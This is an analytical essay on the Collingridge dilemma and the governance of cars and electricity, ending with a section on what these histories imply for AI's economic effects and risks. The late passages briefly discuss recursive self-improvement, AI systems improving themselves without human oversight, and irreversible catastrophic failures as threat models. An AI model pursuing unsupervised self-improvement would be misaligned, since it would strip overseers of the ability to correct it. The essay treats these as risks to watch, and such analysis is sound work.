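Collingridge used the car as an example. He argued that in 1908 people could easily have changed its design and use, but nobody could have foreseen air pollution or lead in gasoline. By the time he was writing, the problems were obvious and the car was very hard to change.

The conclusion follows only if early prediction is impossible and late change is too expensive. The car's history has exceptions to both claims.

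### Could anyone have known early?

Nobody in 1908 could have predicted leaded gasoline, because nobody had yet found the additive. But Clark warned about it before it went on sale, when the additive was new and the car was already well established. Engineers keep adding parts to a technology like the car for decades, and each part has its own early stage, so officials get more than one chance to act early.

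Some harms are also easier to foresee than others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that many effects become evident only after people use a technology on a large scale. This was true of smog, but people foresaw crashes and lead poisoning.

Collingridge wrote that people cannot know enough early on to justify controlling a technology. Whether they know enough depends on how much proof officials demand, as Kehoe and Aub's dispute over lead illustrates. Collingridge knew that experts could influence what officials demand. Genus and Stirling write in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that one obstacle he identified was the domination of a field by a few experts, which they call the "Kehoe" problem.

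### Is late change always expensive?

Some parts of the car system were fairly easy to change even after cars were widespread. In 1975, makers put catalytic converters in most new American cars without altering streets or houses, and older cars wore out over the next fifteen years or so. Suburbs were much harder to change. Officials can still control a mature technology if its parts wear out quickly and makers can replace them without changing much else.

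A change can also be slow without being expensive. Americans used leaded gasoline in road vehicles for 73 years, and for most of that time the government made no serious attempt to remove it. The delay had more to do with who controlled the evidence than with the price of refining. When the Environmental Protection Agency studied the deep cut in lead of 1985, its economists estimated that the benefits would be several times the cost.

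### Keeping decisions correctable

Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve the dilemma. He advised people to choose decisions they could correct, where a mistake "can be discovered quickly and cheaply" and does little damage before someone fixes it. Genus and Stirling list his signs that a technology will be hard to correct: it takes a long time to build, comes in large units, needs a lot of capital and depends on specialised infrastructure. He found these features in nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks and the American space shuttle.

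He also described a "hedging circle" in energy planning. Planners expect demand to grow and build generously to avoid shortages, and the plentiful supply then encourages the growth they expected. American highway departments with a steady income from gasoline taxes followed a similar pattern.

Collingridge's rule does not allow for the value of a commitment that other people can rely on. By that rule, a bus is a better choice than a tram because a company can move a bus route in a week. But a builder may put up flats beside a tram line partly because the company can't easily move the track.

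Flexibility also costs money. Suppose that a town can build one large power station for $100 million or ten small ones for $120 million. With the small stations, it could stop after three, having spent $36 million, if demand failed to grow. If *p* is the chance of that happening, the expected cost of the small stations is:

(1 − p) × $120 million + p × $36 million

This equals $100 million when *p* is about 24 per cent. If demand is more likely than that to fall short, the small stations are the better choice.

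Croy is not satisfied with Collingridge's remedy because, as the sum shows, the town needs at least a rough estimate of *p*, and Collingridge denied that anyone could make reliable predictions so early. Croy replies that people usually know something. He points out that someone considering the electric car in 1990 could foresee its effects much better than anyone in 1908 could foresee those of the car. He recommends developing several options and making sure some are easy to correct.

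Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say, but did not explain how to identify them or how those with little power would be heard.

### Who does the steering?

Thomas Hughes's account of momentum suggests that a system is best steered before momentum builds or when a crisis breaks it. Merz, for example, won Parliament's support for a national grid only after the First World War, and the 1973 oil embargo forced American carmakers to build smaller cars. But historians often infer momentum from a system's failure to change, which does not help an official who has to decide when to act. The effect of a crisis may also be temporary. Americans went back to buying large vehicles when fuel became cheap again.

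Frank Geels concludes that nobody can steer a transition from a single viewpoint, because carmakers, councils and drivers each control only part of the system and react to one another. Britain's conversion to natural gas challenges this conclusion. Between 1967 and 1977, the state-owned gas industry adapted or replaced the appliances of about 13 million customers, district by district. But the industry already owned the pipes, and people went on cooking and heating much as before, so central control may work best when other people have little to change.

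In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), the British historian David Edgerton argues that many histories follow inventions and ignore use, so they concentrate on each technology when it was new and rare. This leaves out older technologies still in use, such as the more than a million horses on which the German army depended in the Second World War. Edgerton asks instead what people used, what the alternatives were and who did the repairs. An official who took his advice would pay more attention to old machines that the government could tax, repair or retire. But a survey of use is less helpful for spotting what comes next, since hardly any electric cars were in use in 1990.

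In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that powerful people steer technology to suit their own interests and beliefs. Workers share the gains only if the technology creates new tasks for them and they can bargain for a share. Acemoglu and Johnson think American mass production eventually met both conditions, because electrified factories needed new kinds of workers and unions became strong in the late 1930s.

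The timing of wage growth is a problem for this account. American industrial wages rose sharply around 1920, when war and then Congress cut off mass immigration, but unions lost members over the next decade. Acemoglu and Johnson could reply that scarcity gives workers power, and that Congress helped create the scarcity. But if anything that raises wages counts as power, high wages can't be evidence for the theory.

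### How the instruments work

A government can create a protected niche by subsidising a new technology, exempting it from tax or buying it for public use. This gives makers customers while they learn to produce it more cheaply. Suppose a car battery costs $20,000, its cost must fall to $10,000 to compete, and the cost drops by 20 per cent each time total output doubles. Since 0.8^3.1 is about 0.5, total output must double about 3.1 times, or grow 8.6-fold. If makers have already produced 100,000 batteries, somebody has to pay extra for about 760,000 more. If the cost stops falling before it reaches $10,000, the battery will still need a subsidy.

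Performance standards, such as a limit on grams of pollution per mile, make companies pay instead. A standard can change every new car, including those sold to people who don't care about pollution. But carmakers know more than regulators about what they can build, and they can use that knowledge to ask for more time, as they did with the 1970 exhaust limits.

Governments can also build infrastructure before there are enough users to pay for it. Drivers hesitate to buy electric cars where there are no chargers, which companies hesitate to install until there are electric cars to use them. Gasoline cars largely avoided this problem because country stores already sold their fuel. But infrastructure built early may stand idle if buyers choose something else.

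A phase-out date influences investment years in advance. A carmaker has less reason to build an engine plant that will take twenty years to pay for itself if the government plans to ban the engines in ten. The date has this effect only while companies believe the government will keep to it. In 2023 the European Union adopted a rule that new cars sold from 2035 must emit no carbon dioxide, but in December 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing this to a 90 per cent cut.

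With public provision, the state supplies a service itself or finances others to supply it, as it did with cooperatives for American farmers. This can reach people whom private companies find unprofitable to serve. But taxpayers bear the loss if the state chooses badly, and governments backed many of the inflexible projects that Collingridge criticised.

### Transition management in the Netherlands

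In 2001 the Dutch government adopted a method for combining such instruments over a generation or more. Jan Rotmans, René Kemp and their colleagues had developed it under the name "transition management". It works in a repeating cycle:

1. Officials bring together a small group of innovators from business, research, government and campaign groups.
2. The group agrees on a long-term vision, such as a clean energy supply, and on several possible routes to it.
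3. Companies and public bodies try out these routes in experiments.
4. The participants compare results, drop what has failed and revise the vision.

Much of this matches Collingridge's advice, because it keeps several options open and expects mistakes.

In 2007 the British social scientists Elizabeth Shove and Gordon Walker criticised the method for hiding politics behind the language of management. Somebody has to define the problem, choose the participants and decide which experiments have succeeded. People disagree about these choices because they want different futures, and a better procedure will not remove the disagreement. A carmaker may think sustainable transport means cleaner engines, while a cyclist may think it means fewer cars. Shove and Walker also argued that the managers are part of the society they want to change, and that researchers had neglected everyday habits, which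 can change without anyone planning it. Rotmans and Kemp replied that they had never promised control, only some influence over direction and speed.

Events in the Netherlands gave the critics some support. The head of Shell's Dutch business chaired the task force on energy, and in 2008 the researchers Florian Kern and Adrian Smith warned that established energy companies were capturing the programme. Renewables supplied only about 4 per cent of Dutch energy in 2010, one of the lowest shares in the European Union, and the government soon wound the programme down. Ten years is a short trial for a method designed to work over a generation, but the experiments did not require any established company to give up its existing business.

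### Norway's electric cars

Norway succeeded in shifting its car market to electric vehicles without banning petrol cars. In 2017, its parliament adopted a goal that all new cars should be zero-emission by 2025. In the first eleven months of 2026, 98 per cent of new cars were fully electric, according to Goodlede's *Over 20,000 new EVs* (2026).

Norway's electric car policy began with a protest in 1989, when the environmental campaigner Frederic Hauge and members of the pop group a-ha imported a converted electric Fiat and refused to pay road tolls. The government exempted electric cars from its purchase tax in 1990, from tolls in 1997 and from value added tax (VAT) in 2001. It later let them use bus lanes and helped to pay for chargers along main roads.

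Norway's exemptions for electric cars had little effect for twenty years, and in 2010 electric cars still made up less than 1 per cent of sales. Then batteries got cheaper and foreign makers released better models. The electric share rose to 17 per cent in 2015, 54 per cent in 2020 and 96 per cent in 2025. Norwegians buy fewer than 200,000 cars a year, too few to have brought down the world price of batteries by themselves. The exemptions made Norwegians early buyers of a technology that mostly developed elsewhere.

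Because Norway already taxed cars heavily, it could favour electric ones by leaving them untaxed. Suppose that a petrol car costs 300,000 kroner before tax. The buyer adds 25 per cent VAT and, say, 60,000 kroner in purchase tax:

300,000 + 75,000 + 60,000 = 435,000 kroner

An untaxed electric car at 400,000 kroner is cheaper than the petrol car, even though it costs more to make. By 2025, the VAT exemption covered only the first 500,000 kroner of an electric car's price (newmobility.news, *Norway to tighten VAT gap*, 2025). The limit fell to 300,000 in January 2026, which adds 25,000 kroner to the price of this car but still leaves it 10,000 cheaper than the petrol one.

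Buyers reacted mainly by changing when they bought. *Verdirapport 4. kvartal 2025*, from Norway's road traffic information council (OFV), describes a rush to register cars before the change. Sales fell in January, but the electric share stayed at about 94 per cent, according to the European Alternative Fuels Observatory's *Nordic car market data January 2026 electric momentum amid market swings* (2026). The government was also raising taxes on petrol cars, which protected the price advantage of electric cars.

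Denmark withdrew support much earlier. It began to phase in its purchase tax on electric cars in 2016, and sales fell from more than 4,000 in 2015 to under 1,000 in 2017. Part of the fall came from buyers bringing their purchases forward, but the market did not recover until the government had restored tax breaks and better cars had arrived. Denmark has far less oil income than Norway, but electric cars made up 90.4 per cent of its car sales in November 2026, according to B.T.'s *Elbilsalget sætter spurten ind inden årsskiftet* (2026).

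Norway's success was expensive. Briefly's *Norway plans to scrap tax exemption for electric vehicles by 2027* gives the government's estimate of the VAT it was losing, about 17.5 billion kroner. Norwegians bought about 172,000 electric cars in 2025, so the average was:

17.5 billion ÷ 172,000 = about 102,000 kroner per car, or roughly $10,000

The opinion article *På tide å innføre moms på elbiler*, in Energi og Klima, cites a much larger figure from the 2025 budget, 49 billion kroner for all the benefits together, but calls it rather theoretical. The state could not have collected the whole sum, because people would have bought fewer or cheaper cars if they had paid the full taxes. The 49 billion equals about 7 per cent of the 698 billion kroner the state expected from oil and gas that year.

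As electric cars became normal, the state increasingly paid people to do what they would have done anyway. If 80 per cent of buyers would now choose an electric car without the VAT exemption, it accounts for only 18 of every 98 electric cars sold. Each additional one then costs:

102,000 × 98 ÷ 18 = about 555,000 kroner

The 80 per cent figure is invented, but Norway has faced the problem it illustrates. The government wrote in *Main tax policy features*, part of its 2026 budget, that the 2025 goal had effectively been achieved, and it proposed to end the exemption in 2027. Electrive's *Norway to keep tax breaks for electric cars a little longer* (2025) reports that parliament agreed only to lower the limit again, to 150,000 kroner. The exemption had acquired defenders, including the Norwegian Electric Car Association, which welcomed the compromise.

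Sales also change faster than the cars on the road. CleanTechnica's *EVs Take 98.4% Share In Norway* (2025) reports that only about 32 per cent of Norway's cars were electric at the end of November 2025. Trucks are further behind. *Hver fjerde nye lastebil elektrisk i år* (Øvrebø, 2026) reports that 25 per cent of new trucks were electric in the first eleven months of 2026, even though the state pays up to 60 per cent of the extra cost. The policy changed which cars Norwegians drive without giving them much reason to drive less. Cheap electric driving also reduced toll income, and Oslo began charging electric cars in 2019.

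### California's zero-emission mandate

California put pressure on carmakers rather than buyers. In January 1990, General Motors showed an electric prototype called the Impact. That September, the California Air Resources Board, which regulates the state's air pollution, ordered the seven largest carmakers to make zero-emission cars 2 per cent of their sales in the state in 1998, 5 per cent in 2001 and 10 per cent in 2003. A carmaker that fell short could buy credits from a company that had exceeded its quota.

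The board retreated several times. In 1996, after carmakers argued that batteries were not ready, it dropped the requirements for the years before 2003 and accepted a small demonstration programme instead. General Motors built just over 1,100 of its EV1, the production version of the Impact, and leased them to drivers. The board then let carmakers meet most of the 10 per cent with hybrids and very clean gasoline cars. Carmakers sued, and in 2002 a federal judge blocked the rules. In 2003 the board gave large carmakers the option of complying by together building 250 fuel-cell cars by 2008, along with hybrids and cleaner gasoline cars. General Motors took back its EV1s and crushed most of them.

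The mandate missed its 2003 target. Batteries were a real obstacle, since the first EV1 had a range of less than 100 miles. But the board depended heavily on the carmakers for information about what was possible, and the carmakers had good reason to be pessimistic.

The mandate's later effects are harder to measure. Alan Cocconi, an engineer who had worked on the Impact, helped found a company whose electric sports car impressed Tesla's founders, and Tesla licensed some of the company's technology. The mandate also made other carmakers help pay for Tesla's growth by buying its credits. In the first quarter of 2013, Tesla earned $68 million from zero-emission credits and reported a profit of $11 million, so it would have made a loss without them, though it might still have survived.

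California revived the mandate in 2012 with requirements that would bring zero-emission cars and plug-in hybrids to about 15 per cent of sales by 2025. Their share of sales reached 25 per cent in 2023. By then the board had ordered a steeper rise, from 35 per cent of 2026 models to 100 per cent in 2035. In June 2025 President Trump signed a measure cancelling federal permission for this rule, and California sued. Federal tax credits of up to $7,500 for buyers ended that September.

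By the third quarter of 2026 the share had fallen to 19.1 per cent, according to the California Energy Commission's *California ZEV Sales Maintain Strong Performance in Q3* (2026). It had been about 29 per cent a year earlier, when buyers were hurrying to get the tax credit. Many Californians now choose ordinary hybrids, which took a record 22.8 per cent of registrations in the first nine months of 2026, according to Claims Journal's *California Hybrid Market Share Hits Record as EV Registrations Decline* (2026).

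Fully electric cars alone made up 16.3 per cent of California's sales in that quarter, compared with 6.4 per cent nationally. If California accounts for about 11 per cent of American car sales, the share in the rest of the country was:

(6.4 − 0.11 × 16.3) ÷ 0.89 = 5.2 per cent

Californians bought electric cars at about three times the rate of other Americans. The mandate cannot account for the whole difference, because California also has high incomes, expensive gasoline, mild winters and its own subsidies. Several other states have adopted its rules, which makes the rest of the country an imperfect comparison.

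The dispute over California's authority continues. On 2 September 2026, a judge stopped the Environmental Protection Agency from sending four other permissions for California's emissions rules to Congress so that Congress could cancel them (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*). Norway's parliament sets the country's car taxes, but California needs federal permission for its standards. A carmaker that doubts the permission will last has less reason to prepare for 2035.

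## What these histories can and cannot say about AI

Economists, computer scientists and AI companies use the history of electricity and the car to argue about artificial intelligence. Some want to forecast how quickly AI will change the economy, and others want a model for governing the technology. AI has meanwhile advanced quickly. By late 2026, AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, often finished software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI models had also settled well-known open problems in mathematics. In May 2026, for example, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

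### Electrification as a forecast

The best-known argument of this kind is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. Such technologies can transform a society, but the change takes decades, and people and institutions influence its course.

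Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of a method, such as a large language model, from the products companies build with it. People then have to adopt the products and adapt their organisations and laws, and each stage has its own speed limit. A better model may appear every few months, but a hospital can't rewrite its procedures that often. Narayanan's World Bank slides, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, use the electrification of factories as the historical parallel for the last stage.

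In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explain that they expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities improve rapidly, because many of the limits lie outside the AI systems. By their reasoning, neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against the forecast, so testing it requires looking at workplaces.

### The car and the New Deal as models

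OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has drawn two different lessons from the same period. *AI in America* (2025) presents one of them, using the car to argue for light national rules. OpenAI wrote that Britain had stunted its car industry with the Red Flag Act of 1865, which made someone walk ahead of each vehicle, while American officials had helped theirs grow. In the same spirit, it wanted the federal government to override state AI laws.

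The history does not fit well. Parliament passed the act for steam-driven road vehicles two decades before Benz patented his car. It exempted light cars from the act in 1896, when Americans owned hardly any cars. American cities had low speed limits in the car industry's early years, and traffic law stayed with the states and cities, which could ignore the model ordinance of the 1920s.

In April 2026 OpenAI cited the Progressive Era, a period of American reform around 1900, and Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal of the 1930s, which it said had "helped modernize the social contract" for a world changed by electricity, engines and mass production (quoted in Gardels, *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*). The company suggested a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth, trials of a four-day week at full pay, and extra unemployment support that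 would start automatically when job losses passed a threshold. On a summary page, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI called the ideas a starting point and offered research grants of up to $100,000.

*No "New Deal" for OpenAI*, a Substack essay, responds that the New Deal was a settlement that organised workers forced on employers after decades of violence. In 1914, for example, the National Guard attacked a camp of striking miners at Ludlow, Colorado, and about 25 people died. OpenAI's paper offers workers a voice but does not mention collective bargaining, and it commits none of the company's money to the wealth fund.

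The essay leaves out how much the Depression contributed. American unions had lost members in the 1920s, and much of their growth came after Congress protected collective bargaining in 1935, so the unions and the law strengthened each other. But the essay's main objection still holds, because the reforms needed a crisis and a political majority, and OpenAI does not explain where either would come from. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, reports that Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment called OpenAI's paper cover for "regulatory nihilism". The economist Lucia Velasco thought it deserved a serious reading, but warned that OpenAI has more at stake in this debate than anyone else. Samuel Insull's career supports her warning, since he asked for state regulation of electricity in 1898 and gained protected monopolies from it.

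In *Welcome to the Machine*, a paper for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, Crews (2026) objects that the New Deal itself was a failure. Crews argues that its programmes entrenched bureaucracy and distorted markets, and that regulators of electricity, cars and aviation made those industries rigid and cost "untold billions", but gives no calculation for that figure. According to federal estimates, the measurable benefits of car safety equipment are more than three times its cost, and nearly all the rural electric cooperatives kept up their loan repayments. Crews has a better case on speed, since American safety regulators took 19 years to write crash rules for electric vehicles.

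### Do the gains wait for reorganisation?

The slow-diffusion argument carries over from factories to AI only if three things are true:

- the largest gains come after firms reorganise
- firms reorganise slowly
- AI cannot do the reorganising itself

To be reassuring about AI's dangers as well, it also needs harms to appear slowly enough for people to correct them.

In surveys from 2026, the gains from AI look much like those from the electric motor in its early years. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69 per cent of their firms actively used AI, but about nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

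Light use is enough to explain small national gains. Narayanan's slides give a range of 0.5 to 3.5 per cent for the share of American working hours in which people use generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. They imply that each of those hours becomes 25 per cent more productive, so the upper end of the range is:

0.035 × 0.25 = 0.00875, or about 0.9 per cent more output per hour overall

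Factory motors in 1899 had a similarly small effect on national output for the same reason. But this reason attributes the delay to how few people use the technology, not to how long users wait for a return. Some users gain at once. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) lists trials in which call-centre workers became 14 per cent more productive with AI, and programmers finished tasks 56 per cent faster, without anyone having to redesign the company first.

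However, speeding up one task does not always speed up the whole job. A firm might take 100 days to launch a product, with 40 spent writing software and 60 on approvals and customer trials. If AI cuts the writing to two days, the launch still takes 62. To save much more time, the firm has to reorganise its approvals and trials. Narayanan and Kapoor report that AI often speeds up parts of a job that were not holding it up.

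The working-hours measure is also becoming less reliable. If an engineer spends ten minutes instructing an agent that then works all night, a survey of human use records only those ten minutes.

### How fast can firms reorganise?

American firms are taking up AI faster than factories took up motors. The share of businesses using AI rose from 17.3 per cent in November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026, according to Census Bureau surveys cited in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Large firms are ahead. Willison (2026) reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* that 40.7 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees use AI.

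The odds used in Fisher and Pry's model allow a rough comparison of speed:

November 2025: 0.173 ÷ 0.827 = 0.21

October 2026: 0.246 ÷ 0.754 = 0.33

The odds of a business using AI rose by 56 per cent in under eleven months. The equivalent odds for factory motors rose by about 20 per cent a year between 1899 and 1909. The comparison overstates AI's relative speed, because a business counts as a user if it used AI at all in the previous two weeks, while the factory figures measure how much of the machinery's power came from motors.

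AI also avoids some of the delays the factories faced, because most offices already have computers and an internet connection. But firms still have old habits and old software, and Yotzov and colleagues found that younger firms used AI more.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that access to a technology is not the same as its diffusion. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before responding, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day. Use rose sharply after the company made ChatGPT choose the model automatically. The low figure supports their point about habits, but the remedy was a product change that took effect for everyone at once.

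The fastest reorganisation has been at the companies that build AI. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September, while engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work. In a September post, the company estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

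A company like Anthropic can make this change unusually easily. Its staff know the tools, much of their work is code that a computer can test, and they don't need anyone's permission to change how they write it. Air traffic controllers, by contrast, still work with technology from the middle of the last century, although the problems caused by the delay are well known. The gap between the two may resemble the one between tram companies, which electrified in little more than a decade, and farms, which took two generations.

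### What has happened to jobs

So far, few employers report that AI has changed how many people they employ. In a Census Bureau survey in the winter of 2025–26, 95.7 per cent of businesses reported no change over the previous six months, 2.3 per cent an increase and 2.0 per cent a decrease (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). The answers were almost the same two years earlier. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7 per cent over the next three years, while employees expect a rise of 0.5 per cent.

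National figures for office work are less reassuring. A study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, reported by Axios in November 2026, found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The study attributes the gap to firms hiring fewer people rather than to layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause.

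AI probably did not start the decline. In September 2023, five months after that comparison starts, only 3.7 per cent of businesses told the Census Bureau that they were using AI to produce goods or services. Higher interest rates and heavy hiring during the pandemic are more likely early causes. AI could still have contributed later, and the employer surveys might not show it, because managers may not think of a job they never created as a cut.

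If AI does turn out to be responsible, newcomers are losing out, whereas the existing operators did worst when telephone companies automated their exchanges. Help for people who have been laid off would not reach these newcomers.

### Can AI do the reorganising?

Critics think AI differs in kind from electricity mainly because an AI agent can write software, draft a plan and carry out parts of it, while an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even the Industrial Revolution is too small a comparison. When machines replaced muscle power, people could move to work that needed their brains. If machines take over that work too, it is unclear what people would move to.

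Other critics put more weight on self-improvement. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, imagines AI systems taking over AI research and building better systems, which then do the research faster. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote it, treats this "recursive self-improvement" as central to his disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. Electricity had only a weak version of it. Factories used electric machines to make better ones, but people still designed them.

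Baily and colleagues distinguish three kinds of technology. Some, like the light bulb, make people more productive as they spread, and growth then returns to its old rate. Others, like the dynamo, keep improving and prompt further inventions, so their effect on growth lasts longer. A third kind, like the microscope, makes research itself more efficient. They find evidence that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope. The history of factory motors can help explain the ways AI resembles the dynamo, but it is a poor guide to a technology that also speeds up invention.

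How much AI speeds up research depends heavily on what is left for people to do. If Claude did its 26 per cent of Anthropic's research instantly and everything else took as long as before, the company would finish the same work faster by a factor of:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) = 1.35

The factor would be 10 at 90 per cent and 100 at 99 per cent. A defender of slow diffusion can point out that the remaining human work still limits the pace, and a critic can answer that the share rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months.

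The remaining work may be the hardest to automate. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results a computer can check and open-ended tasks. They had AI agents do research and write papers on it, and expert reviewers rejected the papers. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent.

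These tests covered only a few problems and models, and newer models have since come out. AI research is also easier to check than most research, because a better training method produces a model that predicts text better, and anyone with the model can measure how well it does so. The evaluation group METR calculated from data OpenAI published in November 2026 that text prediction had improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The figures do not show how much of the improvement came from AI's own work.

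In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI self-improvement would matter less than critics think, because a system that redesigns itself still cannot shorten a drug trial, change a law or persuade a hospital to trust it. They conceded in a note that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems do begin to improve themselves.

By November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan were paying much more attention to AI self-improvement. With Rishi Bommasani, they announced a research organisation, STABL, and made measuring progress towards self-improvement the first of its four research directions. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative, but still think people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They reject both the view that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and the view that society should protect its existing institutions from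 AI. If clinical trials delay new medicines, for example, they want people to ask how to make the trials faster without making them less safe.

Their position is easier to defend than a prediction that everything will take decades, but it gives less guidance about timing. They recommend reforming the institutions that hold AI back, and if governments do so, AI's effects should arrive sooner. They also think resilience, society's ability to absorb shocks, is the most neglected defence against the risks.

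### Will there be time to correct the harms?

Slow harms are not always easier to correct than sudden ones. Leaded gasoline injured people for decades partly because its effects were hard to see. Sudden, visible failures can bring a faster response. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways six days after three of them drove into a closed construction zone, although the company had known of the problem since the spring.

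Software can fail in far more places at once. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70 per cent of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws that security researchers had found with the help of AI models. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), word leaked early, many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes, and the BBC and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers set up by a researcher, but nobody had reported mass attacks. The defences seem to have held, though the margin was days rather than years.

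*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) argues that nuclear technology is a better comparison for AI's worst risks, because some failures would be irreversible. AI may be harder to contain than nuclear weapons, which require rare materials. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can copy them, so the developer can't recall a faulty model the way a carmaker can recall a faulty car.

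Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, so that institutions can react to whatever happens, instead of relying on foreseeing harms. They point out that mental health problems linked to chatbots surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many people predicted had not materialised by 2025. Their advice is sensible for harms that begin small or damage only part of society, but it works less well if the first serious failure is also the worst one.

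### Arguing from two cases

Even if every premise held, two cases would be thin evidence for a general rule about new technologies. Suppose that half of all major technologies broke the pattern of slow diffusion. The chance of picking two that followed it would still be:

(1 − ½)² = 25 per cent

Historians study electricity and the car because they succeeded. Nuclear power once looked equally promising, but by 2000 the United States had only about a tenth of the reactors that officials had expected. Someone who looks only at successes will conclude that patience is rewarded, because the cases in which it wasn't are missing. People also choose the episode that suits them, as OpenAI did when it cited the car to support light rules and the New Deal to support ambitious ones.

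The comparison also depends on how quickly AI spreads. Many displaced workers could retire during a transition that lasted forty years. If the transition took ten years, only about a quarter of an occupation would retire, assuming that people work for forty years and their ages are evenly spread. Most of the others would have to find new work in mid-career, and schools and benefit systems would have a quarter of the time to adjust.

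It is also too early to tell from national figures how fast AI's effects will spread. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Four years after Edison opened Pearl Street, American factories had hardly any electric motors, and Richmond's trams were not yet electric. An economist in 1886 who found no effect on national productivity would have been right, but would have learned little about the 1920s. The critics' scenarios also allow for small economic effects at first, so the 2026 surveys are consistent with both slow diffusion and a sudden acceleration.

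The hardest limit to get around concerns survival. Americans made serious mistakes with cars and electricity, but they were still there to correct them, and a society that a technology had destroyed would leave no historians. Makrehchi observes that history offers no example of a true singularity, a break so complete that existing laws and institutions stop working. That is weaker reassurance than it seems. If a technology carried a 1 per cent chance each year of a disaster beyond repair, the chance of at least one over a forty-year transition would be:

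1 − 0.99⁴⁰ = 33 per cent

The 1 per cent is invented, but two technologies that never carried such a risk cannot show that it is too high.

Makrehchi suggests watching AI directly for signs that it is breaking with the past. The signs include models that improve themselves without human oversight, harm that grows faster than oversight can reduce it, and labour markets, schools and laws that have months to adapt instead of years. Anthropic's figures from August 2026 come close to the first sign but fall short because people still supervised the work.
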